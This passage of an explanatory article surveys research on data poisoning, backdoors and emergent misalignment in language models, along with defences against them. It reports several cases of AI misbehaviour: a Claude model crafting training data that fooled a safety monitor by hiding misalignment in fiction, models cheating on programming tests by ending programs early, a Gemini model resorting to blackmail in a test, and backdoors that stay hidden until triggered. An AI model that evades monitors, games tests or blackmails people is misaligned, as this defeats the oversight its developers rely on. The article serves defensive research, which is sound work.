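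A fixed threshold could matter more for accidents than for attacks. Suppose one document in 30 million teaches the same harmful association. If documents were as long as Souly and colleagues', a corpus of 260 billion tokens would contain about 5 of them, and one of 15 trillion tokens about 300. If the threshold were 250 in both cases, only the larger corpus would cross it, without any attacker. In practice, accidental examples seldom pair the same cue with the same response, and other text often contradicts them.

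### What screening misses

Filters for web text mostly check its form. In a sample of code from one of the anti-AI services, two thirds of the documents contained errors such as false facts, misused functions or broken logic. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report that a public filtering pipeline for code still kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. Three pipelines for ordinary text kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's prose, but the strictest also kept only 0.2% of a raw sample of the web.

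Hu and colleagues argue that a filter needs near-perfect recall when so few documents are enough to create a backdoor. The recall required depends on how many documents the attacker can place. If a backdoor takes 250 documents and the attacker gets 1,000 into the crawl, a filter has to remove more than 75% of them to prevent it. If the attacker gets 10,000 in, the filter has to remove more than 97.5%. Even a mediocre filter therefore forces the attacker to place more documents, though it can't guarantee safety.

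Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and from instructions to repeat text, but preserved about two thirds of false claims about companies. Rewriting may therefore work better against the kind of backdoor behind the 250-document result than against propaganda.

Developers can also screen pages by origin. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing snapshots of a page to find newly added text. None of these methods requires a filter to recognise a false claim. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. This order helps the developer only if inspection detects the poisoning.

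*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that inspecting fine-tuning data can fail. Anthropic researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a safety monitor similar to the ones the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. Voss (2026), in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, reports that the data also misaligned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and an open model with 27 billion parameters.

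The researchers describe the test as deliberately one-sided. An outside attacker would not usually have the monitor to practise against, and screening is only one of several defences at Anthropic. But the experiment shows that examples that each look harmless can together misalign a model, so passing screening is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

### Whether later training removes the poison

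Outside attackers usually can't add to post-training data, because developers prepare it privately. Training on it could therefore remove what an attacker planted in pretraining. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, it did not remove the planted backdoor, which persisted more in larger models.

Reinforcement learning, often the last stage of training, may not help much either. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together. The paper cautions that this may not apply to other models or future versions of Gemini.

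Graf and colleagues, by contrast, found that supervised fine-tuning removed more of the shift in larger models. With a poison share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept 40% of its original shift towards the favoured company after fine-tuning (7.4 of 18.6 points), while the largest kept only 14% (2.6 of 19.0). In the table of matched runs, too, the shifts are similar across model sizes after pretraining but smaller in the larger models after fine-tuning.

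The results may conflict because the studies trained different behaviours. Ordinary fine-tuning conversations resemble a question about two car makers more than a rare trigger, so they may do more to correct a preference than a backdoor. Differences in the amount of pretraining may also explain the conflict. Graf and colleagues used the same number of tokens per parameter at every size, whereas Hu and colleagues' smaller models were more heavily overtrained, which may have made their backdoors easier to erase. If so, the many current models trained far beyond 20 tokens per parameter would lose a backdoor more easily than Hu and colleagues' largest backdoored model did.

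Both studies used small models and left out the training on high-quality text that many developers now include between pretraining and fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues note that the effect of this stage on a backdoor is unknown. There is therefore good evidence that later training fails to remove some backdoors from small models, but not that it fails more often as models grow.

If a backdoor survives, ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Audits for misalignment do better against open misbehaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones, and a human working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotage models without flagging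 the harmless ones. But those models had not been trained to hide, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

Developers can also check an agent's actions instead of the model. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with few permissions, and asking a person to approve risky commands. These measures work regardless of what triggers the behaviour or how many documents planted it.

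### Customer fine-tuning

A customer who fine-tunes a frontier model controls most or all of the examples, so dilution with benign data offers little protection. A few hundred examples of harmful medical advice can misalign models of many sizes, so harmful fine-tuning can be a problem even if frontier models are no more sensitive to it than small ones.

A company that offers fine-tuning has advantages that a pretraining developer lacks. The dataset is small enough to read in full, the damage is normally limited to the customer's copy of the model, and the company can compare that copy with the original. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that narrow fine-tuning left strong biases in a model's internal activity, and that simple tools were enough to identify the subject of the training data from them. A company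 could use such a check to find out what a customer had really taught a model, though it may be less informative when bad examples are a small part of a varied dataset.

Companies could also assess the data before training starts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which a language model rates a dataset on four factors thought to drive emergent misalignment, then flags individual examples for removal. Fiction like Claude's would be a hard test for any method that judges examples one at a time.

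Early stopping is a weaker defence than it appears. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, training on reckless medical advice left very little time to stop, and some checkpoints that looked safe were not. To choose a stopping point, a company has to test for misalignment throughout training, using both general prompts and prompts that resemble the training data.

### A developer's own flawed data

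Developers can misalign their own models without any attacker. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks taken from the real training of Claude Sonnet 3.7. For example, a model could end the program early so that the tests appeared to pass. The cheating generalized to broad misalignment. The data was private, so controlling who could add to it would not have helped.

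Removing the bad examples may not help much either. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* studied two faults in Gemini 3 Flash. The model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers took the version of the model from before fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts, with responses either from a stronger Gemini model or from the data used for OLMo, an open model. Both faults appeared only with the Gemini responses.

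The researchers then traced the confusion about dates to the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, and the blackmail to the 540 where a response involved role-play. Replacing the Gemini responses on those prompts with OLMo's removed each fault. Deleting the prompts had almost no effect, apparently because the remaining Gemini responses still carried enough of the same tendency. Gemini responses to 89 prompts, under 1% of the data, were enough to increase blackmail in a model otherwise trained on OLMo's responses.

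Rosser and Lee found something similar with OLMo in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Filtering had very little effect on most of the broad habits they targeted, such as using bold text or presenting both sides of an issue. Counting bad examples is therefore a poor way to judge the risk from a developer's own data, since the trait can be spread thinly over thousands of examples that no filter would flag. Supplying good responses to the same prompts seems to work better than deleting the bad examples, which agrees with Epifano's results on repairing models with corrected medical answers.

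Another defence, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions instead of the responses. During training, developers use the prompt to request the bad behaviour or to say it is acceptable, so producing it is no longer a sign of bad character. This was one of three measures that worked in Anthropic's cheating experiments, along with preventing the cheating and making the training more diverse. But according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026), models protected this way pass the standard test for emergent misalignment and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the original training. The developer also has to know which behaviour to name, so the method is more useful against known cheating than against a backdoor planted by someone else.

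Canale's results and those for GPT-4.1 suggest that larger models might need fewer examples to correct as well as to corrupt. Corrections may also carry over from small models to larger ones. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents developed fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour that also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

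Being able to correct a model with few examples would help most with faults a developer can see, such as cheating on tests or bad advice from a customer's model. It would help much less with a backdoor learned from web data, because the developer wouldn't know it was there.
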